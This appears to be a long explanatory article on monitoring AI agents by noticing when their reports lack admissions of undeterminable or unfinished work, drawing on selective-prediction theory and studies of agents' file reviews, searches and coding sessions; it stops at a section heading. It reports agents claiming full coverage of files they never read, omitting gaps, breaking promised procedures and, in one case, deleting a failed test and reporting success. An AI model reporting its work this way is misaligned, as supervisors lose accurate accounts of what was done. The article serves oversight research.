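# Treating a missing "I cannot determine this" as a warning sign when monitoring AI agents

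## What a missing admission is, and the theory of when to abstain

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as file readers, search and code. People give agents work that nobody then repeats, such as reviewing a code repository, sorting an archive or extracting terms from contracts. The supervisor mostly sees the final report, and may use a monitor, which is a person, program or second model that reviews runs and flags the ones that deserve a closer look. Many monitors search for something present in a run, such as a forbidden command, but a monitor can also look for a missing admission. Some tasks cannot be fully completed because documents are illegible, evidence conflicts or files go unread, and an honest report on such a task says so. If the report doesn't, the agent may have guessed or skipped work.

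Suppose a company gives an agent 40 supplier contracts and asks for five fields from each: renewal date, notice period, liability cap, governing law and price-adjustment clause. The agent has to mark each of the 200 fields "found" (with the value), "absent" or "cannot determine". Some of the contracts are old scans, a few have amendments that contradict the main text, and two refer to an annex that nobody attached. The agent marks all 200 fields "found" or "absent".

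The contracts may have been cleaner than they looked. The agent may instead have entered "30 days" wherever it could not read the notice period, which is a decent guess for a supplier contract, or it may never have opened the last six files. The 200 entries could look the same to the supervisor in all three cases. "Absent" entries deserve particular suspicion, because they are justified only after reading the whole contract, including the annex, and an agent can easily write "absent" when it should write "cannot determine".

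### What an agent can leave unsaid

Sometimes the evidence does not contain the answer to an item. If the agent reports this, the entry is an unresolved item. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes questions that nobody could answer with the given inputs (such as the current time, for a system with no clock) from questions that a particular model cannot answer but others could. The missing annex is of the first kind. A monitor can rely more on such cases, because a careful person with the same files could not answer either. A task's undeterminable share is the fraction of its items that such a person could not answer.

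An agent may also have good reason not to act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agents cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed. They told the user, but the reservation was already lost. The researchers built 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask on the other. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. For tasks that change something in the world, the researchers checked the log for the critical call and also had a model judge the final response, since some agents carried out the action and then claimed to have refused. For tasks that produce only a report, they judged only the response. The contract task is of this second type, so its log has no critical call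 to check.

An agent may also leave some of its input unprocessed, even when the documents are perfectly legible. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared agents' final reports on file reviews with their tool logs. It labelled an incomplete run an admission if the agent disclosed that it had not covered every file, an omission if the agent did not mention the gap, and an overclaim if the agent explicitly claimed full coverage. Admissions were the rarest of the three. For counting purposes, "admission" needs a broader definition than the paper's, one that includes unresolved items as well as statements that some of the work was not done.

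A monitor can have up to three sources: the final report, the log of tool calls and the input files. It can count admissions in the report, use the log to compute work coverage (the fraction of the assigned input that entered the agent's context), and check the input files to see whether page seven is legible. The log therefore shows when the agent skipped a contract, but it usually doesn't show when the agent guessed. It shows only that the agent opened the bad scan, got garbled text back and then entered "30 days". *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that an agent typically proceeds silently, "leaving no record of what it did not know". Somebody has to reread the scan to catch the guess directly. Counting admissions is appealing mainly because it takes much less work.

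### Selective prediction

The theory of when to withhold an answer is older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimum rejection rule for pattern recognition systems and a general relation between how often a system errs and how often it rejects. The field that grew from this is called selective prediction, or learning with a reject option.

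A predictor produces an answer for any input, and a selection rule decides whether that answer goes out. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) give two broad reasons for withholding an answer. Ambiguity rejection applies when the predictor cannot recover the right answer from what it has. Sometimes this is because the input lacks the necessary information, as when the notice period in a contract is smudged, and then more training does not help. Novelty rejection applies when the input is too unlike anything in the training data, which may be true of a contract drafted under an unfamiliar legal system.

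Two numbers describe the result. The answer rate is the number of items answered divided by the number of items (the literature calls it "coverage", which invites confusion with work coverage). The error rate among answered items is the number of wrong answers given divided by the number of answers given. In practice the selection rule is usually a threshold on some confidence score, and moving the threshold trades one number against the other. With invented figures, let the agent's 200 contract entries contain 20 mistakes:

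| Entries withheld | Answer rate | Mistakes left | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 | 10% |
| The 20 least certain | 90% | 8 | 4.4% |
| The 60 least certain | 70% | 4 | 2.9% |
| 20 at random | 90% | 18 (on average) | 10% |

Plotting the error rate against the answer rate for every threshold gives the trade-off curve. In this example, the first 20 abstentions remove 12 mistakes and 8 good entries, while the next 40 remove 4 mistakes and 36 good entries. The random row has fewer mistakes in total even though no decision has improved, so the amount of abstention is a poor guide to its quality.

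*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with two models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of all questions asked, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and 4.95% correctly, compared with 8% and 72% for the second. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, since the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison requires both models to answer the same share of questions.

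### Chow's rule

The best point on the curve for an agent depends on how much an error costs compared with an abstention. Suppose a wrong entry costs the company 10, an abstention costs 1 because somebody has to look at the contract, and a correct entry costs nothing. If the chance of error on an item is *p*, answering costs 10*p* on average and abstaining costs 1, so the agent should abstain whenever *p* exceeds 10%. In general, the threshold is the cost of an abstention divided by the cost of an error.

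Suppose a smudged notice period could be 30, 60 or 90 days, and the agent's best guess has an even chance of being right. Guessing has an expected loss of 5, compared with 1 for answering "cannot determine". Over a dozen such fields, the company would expect to lose 60 if the agent guessed and 12 if it abstained. On a field where the agent is 97% sure, the expected loss from guessing is only 0.3, so abstaining would be wasteful.

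The rule requires knowing only which side of each threshold a probability falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a yes-or-no example in which an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error. The classifier should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answer no when it is below 20%, and abstain in between, so the answer is yes whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

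Assigning a loss to each abstention can be hard, but a designer has other options. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compared three ways of setting the goal. The designer can assign a loss to abstaining, as above, cap the error rate among answered items and seek the highest answer rate under that cap, or fix a minimum answer rate and seek the fewest errors. They proved that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, differing only in the threshold: give the best available answer when its expected loss is below the threshold, abstain when it is above, and treat a loss exactly equal to the threshold as a special case.

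Ravikumar writes the rule in terms of rewards, which is handy for seeing what an agent has an incentive to do. The confidence above which answering pays is

*p*\* = (reward for abstaining − reward for a wrong answer) / (reward for a right answer − reward for a wrong answer).

With the contract costs entered as rewards of −1, −10 and 0, this comes to 9/10, the same rule as before. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, as on many benchmarks, *p*\* is zero and any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining. Ravikumar also stresses that no single threshold suits every domain. There is therefore no universally correct number of abstentions. If a wrong liability cap costs a company 100 times as much as a second look, the company should want "cannot determine" once the chance of error reaches 1%, and it should expect more of these answers from the same contracts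 than it would at the 10-to-1 ratio above.

### Confidence, ranking and the decision to abstain

An agent with accurate confidence may still fail to abstain at the right times, because three separate abilities are involved and a model can have one without the others.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A calibrated model's confidence can still be useless for identifying its mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

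The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called ranking, or discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance, 1.0 perfect). Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they report for realistic factual questions, the loss was still about 28%. Better calibration alone does not reduce this loss. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) explains that rescaling confidence without reordering the answers does not change selective performance. A good ranking is enough to choose the 20 contract entries most likely to be wrong, but applying Chow's rule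 at a fixed 10% threshold also requires scores that are roughly accurate near that threshold.

A model also has to act on its confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, zero for abstaining, and a stated penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The confidence a model needs to justify answering rises with the penalty, reaching 91% at 10 points. Yet the models almost never abstained at any penalty. GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51% on a set of very hard questions but still answered most of them. When the researchers applied the optimal rule to its stated confidences, its average score at high penalties rose from −0.69 to almost zero. Those confidences therefore contained at least some of the information needed to decide when to abstain, but the model did not use it.

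That result appears to conflict with *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). Kumaran and colleagues measured models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Confidence was by far the best predictor of which questions the models declined. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, abstentions fell when they raised the internal confidence signal and rose when they lowered it. They describe abstention as a two-stage process in which the model forms a confidence signal and then applies a threshold to it. The most likely explanation for the conflict is the difference in prompts. Kumaran and colleagues urged the models to play safe or told them which threshold to use, whereas Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the models to work out the threshold themselves. If so, the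 models are weaker at the second stage than at the first.

The second stage also varies widely between models. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports overall abstention rates from 4% to 46% across sixteen combinations of model and dataset. In all sixteen, models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right. An abstention is therefore evidence of error, but abstention rates depend heavily on the model.

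### The proposal

The monitor compares the number of admissions in a batch of work with the expected count. If there are far fewer than expected, somebody should look more closely. The expected count depends on the share of the task that cannot be determined, the agent's admission rate (how often it reports a gap where one exists) and its false abstention rate (how often it gives up on items it could have settled).

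Suppose a careful reviewer would have left 12 of the 200 contract fields open, and the agent left none. If the agent reported most such gaps in earlier batches, a count of zero is strange, and it is worth spending an afternoon checking the scans. But an agent that never writes "cannot determine" would produce a zero for any batch, so the count gives the supervisor no information about this one, and the problem is with the agent in general. In either case the flag is only a reason to check, since the agent may have read every page and been right.

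An agent can also make a normal number of admissions but make them on the wrong items. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to decide in advance whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. One model chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could actually solve, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right. Similarly, an agent that made twelve admissions on the wrong twelve fields would pass a check that only counted them. Averages can also hide problems in a subset. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a threshold was set to keep overall errors within a limit, errors exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials after a mild shift in the mix of question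 types. This is a reason to count admissions on scanned contracts separately from those on clean files.

No published study appears to have tested this monitor as a whole on agents. Anyone who wants to use it has to assemble it from parts that researchers have tested separately, including the theory of selective prediction, the comparison of reports with logs, and measurements of how often agents abstain when they should. Ravikumar comes closest to the proposal, arguing that benchmarks should publish abstention rates alongside accuracy because 85% accuracy with 5% abstention is a different performance from 85% accuracy with 40% abstention. But Ravikumar limits that argument to questions with discrete answers and leaves multi-step work as an open problem.

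Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian have the same reservation about the theory in general. The theory treats each answer as a single decision, but an agent's decision at one step carries over uncertainty from earlier steps. If the agent guesses at a blurred signing date and then calculates the renewal date from it, the arithmetic is correct and the renewal date looks certain. Unless the agent recorded its doubt when it read the signing date, neither field will be marked "cannot determine".

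## How often agents' reports leave out unfinished work

Counting admissions is useful only if agents sometimes make them. The most direct measurement of how often they do comes from OverclaimBench (September 2026), a test suite of long but feasible tasks. Smyth and colleagues sorted the incomplete file reviews into admissions, omissions and overclaims.

### File reviews in OverclaimBench

The suite has five scenarios. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a cloud infrastructure configuration (100 files) and a go/no-go decision on releasing a payments service (221 files). Two involve text: vetting 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off and turning 519 documents from a software team's backlog into a plan for the next round of work. In every scenario, the agent delivers a one-page brief. The prompt also asks it to report how it scoped its review,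 so an agent that doesn't mention unread files has left them out despite being asked about scope.

The researchers did not break any tools or withhold any files. They ran eight proprietary models in their makers' own command-line tools, the same programs that developers use, and four open-weight models in Claude Code, Anthropic's version of such a tool. Each model had 20 attempts at each scenario, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Context limits don't explain why proprietary models left files unread, because the largest scenario is about 381,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the smallest of those models' context windows holds 500,000. The researchers could not rule out that context limits affected the open-weight models.

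They computed work coverage from the log. For each file, they listed the lines that occur in no other file of the scenario, ignoring differences in case, punctuation and spacing. A file counted as touched if a tool returned at least one of those lines to the main agent or a subagent (a second agent that does part of the job for the first). The line could come from opening the file, a search or a bulk command. A filename in a directory listing was not enough. A search for "renewal" that returned one such line from each of 40 contracts would count as touching all 40.

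The rule is lenient, and many runs that passed it were far from thorough. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. One GPT-5.6-sol run passed after reading 57% of the lines in the proof collection, although its report described reading all 240 proofs.

Even so, the agent touched every file in only 366 of the 1,140 runs (32.1%). A model judge sorted the other 774 by what the agent disclosed. The agent admitted the gap in 152 runs (19.6%), left it out in 213, and claimed a full review in 409. The judge's verdicts were fairly stable. When the researchers had it judge each run eight times, it gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had left out the gap or claimed a full review, which does not affect the admission rate.

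In one extreme overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Omissions are often subtler. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, which was true, but the contents of 85 modules never entered its context. A monitor that looked only for false statements would pass that report, but checking for a missing admission of unfinished work would catch both the omission and the overclaims.

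The best admissions were specific enough for a supervisor to know which work still needed checking. Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, gave the number for each folder, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

The models differed widely, as these run counts show:

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted gap | Left gap out | Claimed full review | Admission rate |
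|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 15% |
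| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 4% |
| All | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 20% |

Equally thorough agents can differ in how often they report unfinished work. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol touched every file about equally often, but Opus 5 disclosed that the work was incomplete in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs, while GPT-5.6-sol did so in 3 of 59. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim of full coverage, but it usually didn't mention the files it had missed.

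Admissions were also more common in the proof review than in the other scenarios. When the researchers chose runs to illustrate each label, they found no clear-cut admission in the security audit or the backlog task. Over the whole set, the absence of an admission was almost useless for judging whether a run was incomplete, since 67.9% of all runs were incomplete, compared with 63.0% of runs without an admission.

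### What the unread files contained

Each scenario had between one and four planted defects, such as a billing service that stores full card numbers or a fraud alarm with its response switched off. The share of defects an agent missed shows whether the unread files mattered. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most, 76.8%. Those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%, those that didn't mention the gap missed 42.0%, and those that touched every file missed 32.4%.

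That doesn't mean that admitting gaps makes a review worse. The agent writes the admission after it finishes reading, so deleting it would not have uncovered more defects. The difference came from what the agents had read. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines had entered their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The proof review also pushes the figure up, because its defects were hard to spot and it produced a large share of the admissions. A missed defect does less damage when the supervisor knows the review was partial than when the report gives no reason to look for it.

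Agents often left runs incomplete without admitting it. Each run gave the agent one chance to report each defect in its scenario. Agents missed 1,702 of the 3,420 total chances, and 993 of those misses (58%) occurred in incomplete runs with no admission. In these cases, a flag for the missing admission could lead somebody to the problem.

Another 342 misses (20%) occurred in runs that touched every file. Some of those agents had not read the lines that mattered, but an agent can also read a defect and fail to report it. The researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file, though they have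 not established this. The log of such a run shows full coverage, so comparing the report with the log would not reveal the problem.

### What changed when agents had to use subagents

An agent with too much to read can hand parts of the job to subagents. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, the researchers required three Claude models and three GPT models to use subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them from doing so in the other half. With subagents, the agents touched 97.3% of the files on average, up from 86.9%, and reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, out of 600 in each condition.

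Among the reviews that remained incomplete, however, the share without an admission rose from 80.7% when agents worked alone to 93.8% when they used subagents. That works out to a drop in admissions from 66 to 12, or 82%, while incomplete reviews fell by only 43%. A supervisor used to agents working alone would therefore expect far too many admissions from the same models working with subagents.

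The drop came mainly from the Claude models, since the GPT models disclosed very little in either condition. The main agent may not have known what its subagents had skipped, or the remaining gaps may have been smaller and easier to overlook. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Within a family, more capable models were no more likely to disclose the gaps they left.

Smyth and colleagues warn against treating any of their rates as general. They used only five scenarios, and repeating them 20 times did not add variety. They deliberately made the tasks demanding, with large collections and evidence scattered over many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model, although Opus 5 still had the highest admission rate. Agents may also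 behave better when they suspect a test, in which case the rates in real use would be worse.

### Searches that stop too early

Unfinished work of this kind also occurs in search tasks. A search agent often has to find an answer that meets several conditions, such as a singer with a particular birthplace, award and record label. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave such agents 215 questions, each with at least three independent conditions. A second model kept a ledger for each candidate answer, recording whether the search results supported each condition and whether the agent believed the candidate met it.

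The researchers use the term "illusory completion" for cases in which the agent treats the question as solved although some condition is unsupported or contradicted. This can happen in four ways:

- The agent asserts that a condition holds without any evidence.
- It overlooks evidence against its answer.
- It repeats searches that turn up nothing new and then gives up.
- It stops without ever addressing one of the conditions.

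Even the most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, gave an answer with at least one unsupported condition on 52.1% of the questions, and the worst agent did so on 94.9%. About 19% of Tongyi DeepResearch's answers were correct but not fully verified, so a supervisor who only marked answers right or wrong would not notice the missing checks. The study did not count how often agents disclosed these gaps in the evidence.

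Agents may fail to admit gaps because they lose track of what they have not checked and so cannot report it. The researchers gave some agents a running list of which conditions the evidence supported so far. With the list, an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b left conditions unsupported in 49.8% of its answers instead of 76.3%, and its accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. That agent had apparently been losing track, but the list barely helped Tongyi DeepResearch, whose rate of answers with unsupported conditions went from 52.1% to 51.4%.

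Early stopping was also the most common reason for incomplete runs in *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open, and 219 reached the action limit. Two reviewers labelled the agents' closing summaries and found 717 that clearly claimed completion. Of these, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome.

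### Promises about method

An agent can also misreport its work before starting, by promising a procedure that it then doesn't follow. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) introduces BS-Bench, a benchmark that compares such promises with tool logs. In its basic task, the agent has to check 50 files by reading them one at a time, but it also has a tool that handles them in a batch. Under the default wording, six models agreed to the procedure in at least 90% of 60 sessions but followed it in none. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed and then took the shortcut in all ten of its sessions.

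An agent that breaks its promise about method may still bring every file into its context with a batch call, so the zero doesn't measure gaps in coverage. The default wording was also only "check these files". When Shin explicitly prohibited batch reading, compliance rose to at least 90% in four of the six models, and a single correction during the session fixed all 30 sessions in which Shin tried it. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, are also several generations old.

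The differences between tasks are more likely to be reliable. The same models complied 97% of the time when told to record a reason for each decision, but 4% of the time when told to mask personal data before analysing a file. The final text shows the written reasons but usually not the order of the steps. Shin attributes the pattern to training in which rewards depend on the text and not on observed behaviour.

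Shin also asked nine people to judge from the text alone whether the agent had followed the procedure in each session. Their majority vote identified none of the 15 sessions in which it had. The raters were not experts, but the result supports using logs to check how much of the work an agent did, since they could not tell an honest "I read each file" from a false one.

### What a normal summary leaves out

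Every summary omits something, so a monitor needs to know how much omission is normal. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied this with SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. On average, the agent's closing message referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. A model reconstructing the types of action from the message alone scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

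Reports leave out much of the log mainly because they are short. The median session contained 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and readers don't want a report as long as the log. Reports also left out about as much when the work had problems as when it didn't, with only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log missing in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A supervisor should therefore not treat an unmentioned action as a warning sign, though a missing admission might be one.

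Agents seem to rarely admit unfinished work in these reports. Among 20,641 claims, the researchers counted 1,075 about things the agent had not done, or roughly one for every five reports. The number of admissions is lower still, because that count includes reassurances such as "I did not modify the config".

The study also compared reports with the plans agents had stated earlier. When an agent kept to its plan, its report matched its actions. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than its actions (rank correlation 0.55). An agent that planned to read 40 contracts and stopped after 34 might therefore report reading all 40. The comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it does not prove that the reports were false.

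Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had also hoped to measure false claims. They used a model to check claims against the log, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of the 99 claims, and the human coder accepted 36. One rejected claim was "All tests pass", from an agent that had only searched through the test files. They concluded that their checker was too lenient to support an estimate, and other automated checkers may have the same problem.

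### Why the rates in ordinary use are so much lower

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) also studied SWE-chat but reported a far smaller number. It used a model judge to look for overselling, in which an agent presents its work as more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. For example, one agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported "Integration Tests Converted". The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce, the AI research organisation that carried out the study.

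In OverclaimBench, by comparison, agents left out or denied the gap in 80.4% of incomplete runs. Part of the difference comes from the studies' denominators. Zhang's figures are shares of all sessions, many of which presumably had no gap to admit. As a share of all runs, including those in which agents touched every file, the OverclaimBench figure is 54.6%.

Reported rates also depend on how serious a lapse must be to count. Zhang counted overselling as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to production, and refined the judge's instructions to avoid false alarms in severe cases. OverclaimBench counts every undisclosed gap, even a single untouched file.

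The two results could be consistent, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose agents leave work unfinished in 10% of ordinary sessions, fail to report it in 80% of those, and a fifth of those omissions count as severe. Severe overselling would then appear in 1.6% of sessions, even though agents reported unfinished work only 20% of the time, about the same rate as in OverclaimBench. Nobody has measured those three quantities in ordinary use, so the low rate in SWE-chat does not show that agents there report unfinished work more often.

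Some gaps are also harder for a judge to spot in ordinary sessions. Smyth and colleagues had a fixed list of files the agent was supposed to read. A judge reading the transcript of an ordinary session has to infer what the developer wanted, and may not notice that the agent never read a relevant file.

There are also reasons to expect a real difference in behaviour. OverclaimBench tasks are long and tedious, and the agent works alone until it delivers its brief. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that the agents he uses in his own work frequently oversell what they have done, but he often gives them very difficult or hard-to-check tasks and lets them run for a long time without supervision. He expects this to make the problem more common and more visible than in typical use.

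A developer who is present can split the work into smaller steps, ask whether the tests really ran, and get a correction before the final report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from exchanges like these, in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. This method can find only claims that somebody questioned, and nobody is questioning an agent that works overnight on 40 contracts.

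No study has varied severity, difficulty and user presence one at a time with the same agents, so nobody knows how much each affects the rates. But rates vary widely even under a fixed definition. Zhang used the same judge on two collections of sessions and found far more severe overselling in one than in the other. The cause could be the tasks, the users or the models, and Zhang warns that the data do not support comparisons between models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani found that false claims of success made up 45–48% of failures on simulated customer-service tasks in the airline and retail settings but only 3% in telecom, where the agent shares control with the customer.

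The company with the 200 contract fields therefore cannot use an admission rate from any of these studies. In OverclaimBench alone, the rate was 4% or 41% depending on the model, and requiring subagents cut it from 19% to 6% across the six models in that experiment. The company would have to measure its own agent's rate on the same kind of documents, with the same tools and instructions.

It would also need to separately measure how often the agent reports unresolved items, because every gap in OverclaimBench is a file the agent could have read.

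## How input is cut off without the agent noticing

Some of an agent's input may disappear before the agent sees it. The harness is the software between a model and its tools. It runs the tool calls, turns the results into text and controls how much of that text the model receives. Harnesses and tools need limits because a database can return more text than any model can read. But if they cut text without indicating that they have done so, which is called silent truncation, the agent can unknowingly write a false report.

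### One hundred of 340 invoices

Suppose the company from the contract example asks an agent to check September's invoices against its purchase orders and list any it cannot resolve. There are 340 invoices. The agent calls the accounting system's search tool, which returns at most 100 records at a time, newest first. The system also returns a field showing that there are more records, but the code that passes the result to the agent drops that field. The agent receives 100 complete records, checks each one properly, finds a matching order for each and reports "100 invoices checked, none unresolved".

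The agent did check 100 invoices, had no trouble with any of them and had no evidence of others. Its report is still the wrong answer to the request, because nobody has checked the other 240. A supervisor who doesn't know the total will assume September is settled. If the older invoices are mostly scans, the missing 240 may also include nearly all the illegible ones. If 5% of invoices can't be determined, the full month should produce about 17 unresolved items, so a monitor would be right to flag a report that lists none, even though the agent wrote it sincerely.

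### Where content can disappear

Real search tools have limits like this one. In *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan audited 15 scientific tools that agents can call. One searches EMDB, a structural biology archive with more than 61,000 entries, but returns at most 1,000 records. The researchers confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed although something was missing or unusable. They traced 52 to the databases' own programming interfaces and 25 to wrappers, the code that connects those interfaces to the agent. They tested places where they already suspected a fault, so these numbers don't show how common such faults are.

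Agents may also fail to ask for further pages when they can. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers. When a response was too long, the agent could request the next part, but none did. The logs come from a single deployment, and no one outside the study has confirmed the finding.

Character caps cause similar losses in file readers and command-line tools. *passthrough_max_chars truncates output silently (no marker)* (2026) is a report on the issue tracker of RTK, a program that shortens command output for agents. It describes an agent that asked for the history of a code branch with 252 commits (saved changes). RTK stopped at about 2,000 characters and returned roughly 50 commits, with no marker to show that the output had been cut. The agent planned a rewrite of the branch's history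 for "50 commits" and later had to redo the work.

The best measurements come from Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*. Their agent looks for the causes of computer faults in records of Linux activity. Over 720 runs, its harness truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before they reached the model, although the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window. The harness kept only the beginning of each truncated result, and because the fields always came in the same order, it repeatedly dropped the same ones. Among the truncated results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and a later one in 4.7%. When the researchers applied the same truncation to a result from a production system, it removed all 128 records in the later list, which held the evidence of the fault.

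Losing data does not always change an agent's answer. In a controlled experiment, Sehgal and colleagues tested an agent on faults it could also find another way. The agent named the right cause in all 15 runs with part of its input cut off and in 14 of 15 with the input intact, but the cut raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68. An agent that doesn't know an invoice exists has no comparable second way to find it.

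Text extraction can also lose content. A scanned invoice is an image, so a reader that extracts only embedded text returns nothing for it. If a file mixes typed and scanned pages, the agent may receive the typed pages joined together, with nothing to mark where the scans were. Web pages can lose their content too. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Cascade-Interpreted and Explicit vs Raw* describes tests of Cascade, the agent in the Windsurf code editor, with various models. For one long tutorial, the page-fetching tool returned 53 chunks of menus and other page elements but none of the tutorial's text, so even agents that read every chunk missed all of it.

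An agent can also lose content after reading it. When a session outgrows the context window, many harnesses compact it, replacing older material with a summary or a selection. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, the model doesn't see the discarded material in later steps. A harness may also shorten individual results. In one run described in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), the harness cut the agent's view of an older tool result from 26,684 characters to 512, but kept the full copy on file. An agent that noted "supplier name illegible" on invoice 12 may therefore have no trace of the note when it writes its report after invoice 340. Work coverage would still look perfect, because the invoice did enter the context.

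Compaction can make uncertain results look confirmed. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents cases in Claude Code in which a command timed out partway through. The summary recorded the partial output as confirmed results, and later sessions relied on that summary without checking.

Models also have a limit on how much they can write in one response. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that OpenCode, a coding agent, hit a cap of 32,000 tokens in 38 of 447 trials. Of those trials, 7.9% succeeded, compared with 75.9% of the rest. The cap may not explain the difference, since prompting the agent to continue after a cut produced no detectable improvement. A cut in the final report is a bigger problem for a monitor, because if the agent puts its list of unresolved invoices last, the cap can remove that list and leave the rest intact.

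Findings can also get lost between agents. Sehgal and colleagues' agent split its investigation among workers, similar to subagents. In one set of 554 workers, 98 passed nothing to the stage that wrote the verdict. This looked the same as if they had found nothing.

The last place data can be cut off is the database or form where the agent writes its results. CLI Agent Spec's *Silent Data Truncation*, part of a set of design rules for command-line tools, gives the example of an agent that attaches 11 tags to a record with room for ten. The tool drops the eleventh and reports success. Free-text notes are riskier for this kind of monitoring. Suppose the agent writes "Amounts match the order and receipt note; tax number illegible" in a field that holds 40 characters. The database stores only "Amounts match the order and receipt note", which leaves out the agent's admission that it couldn't read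 the tax number.

### What the agent could have known

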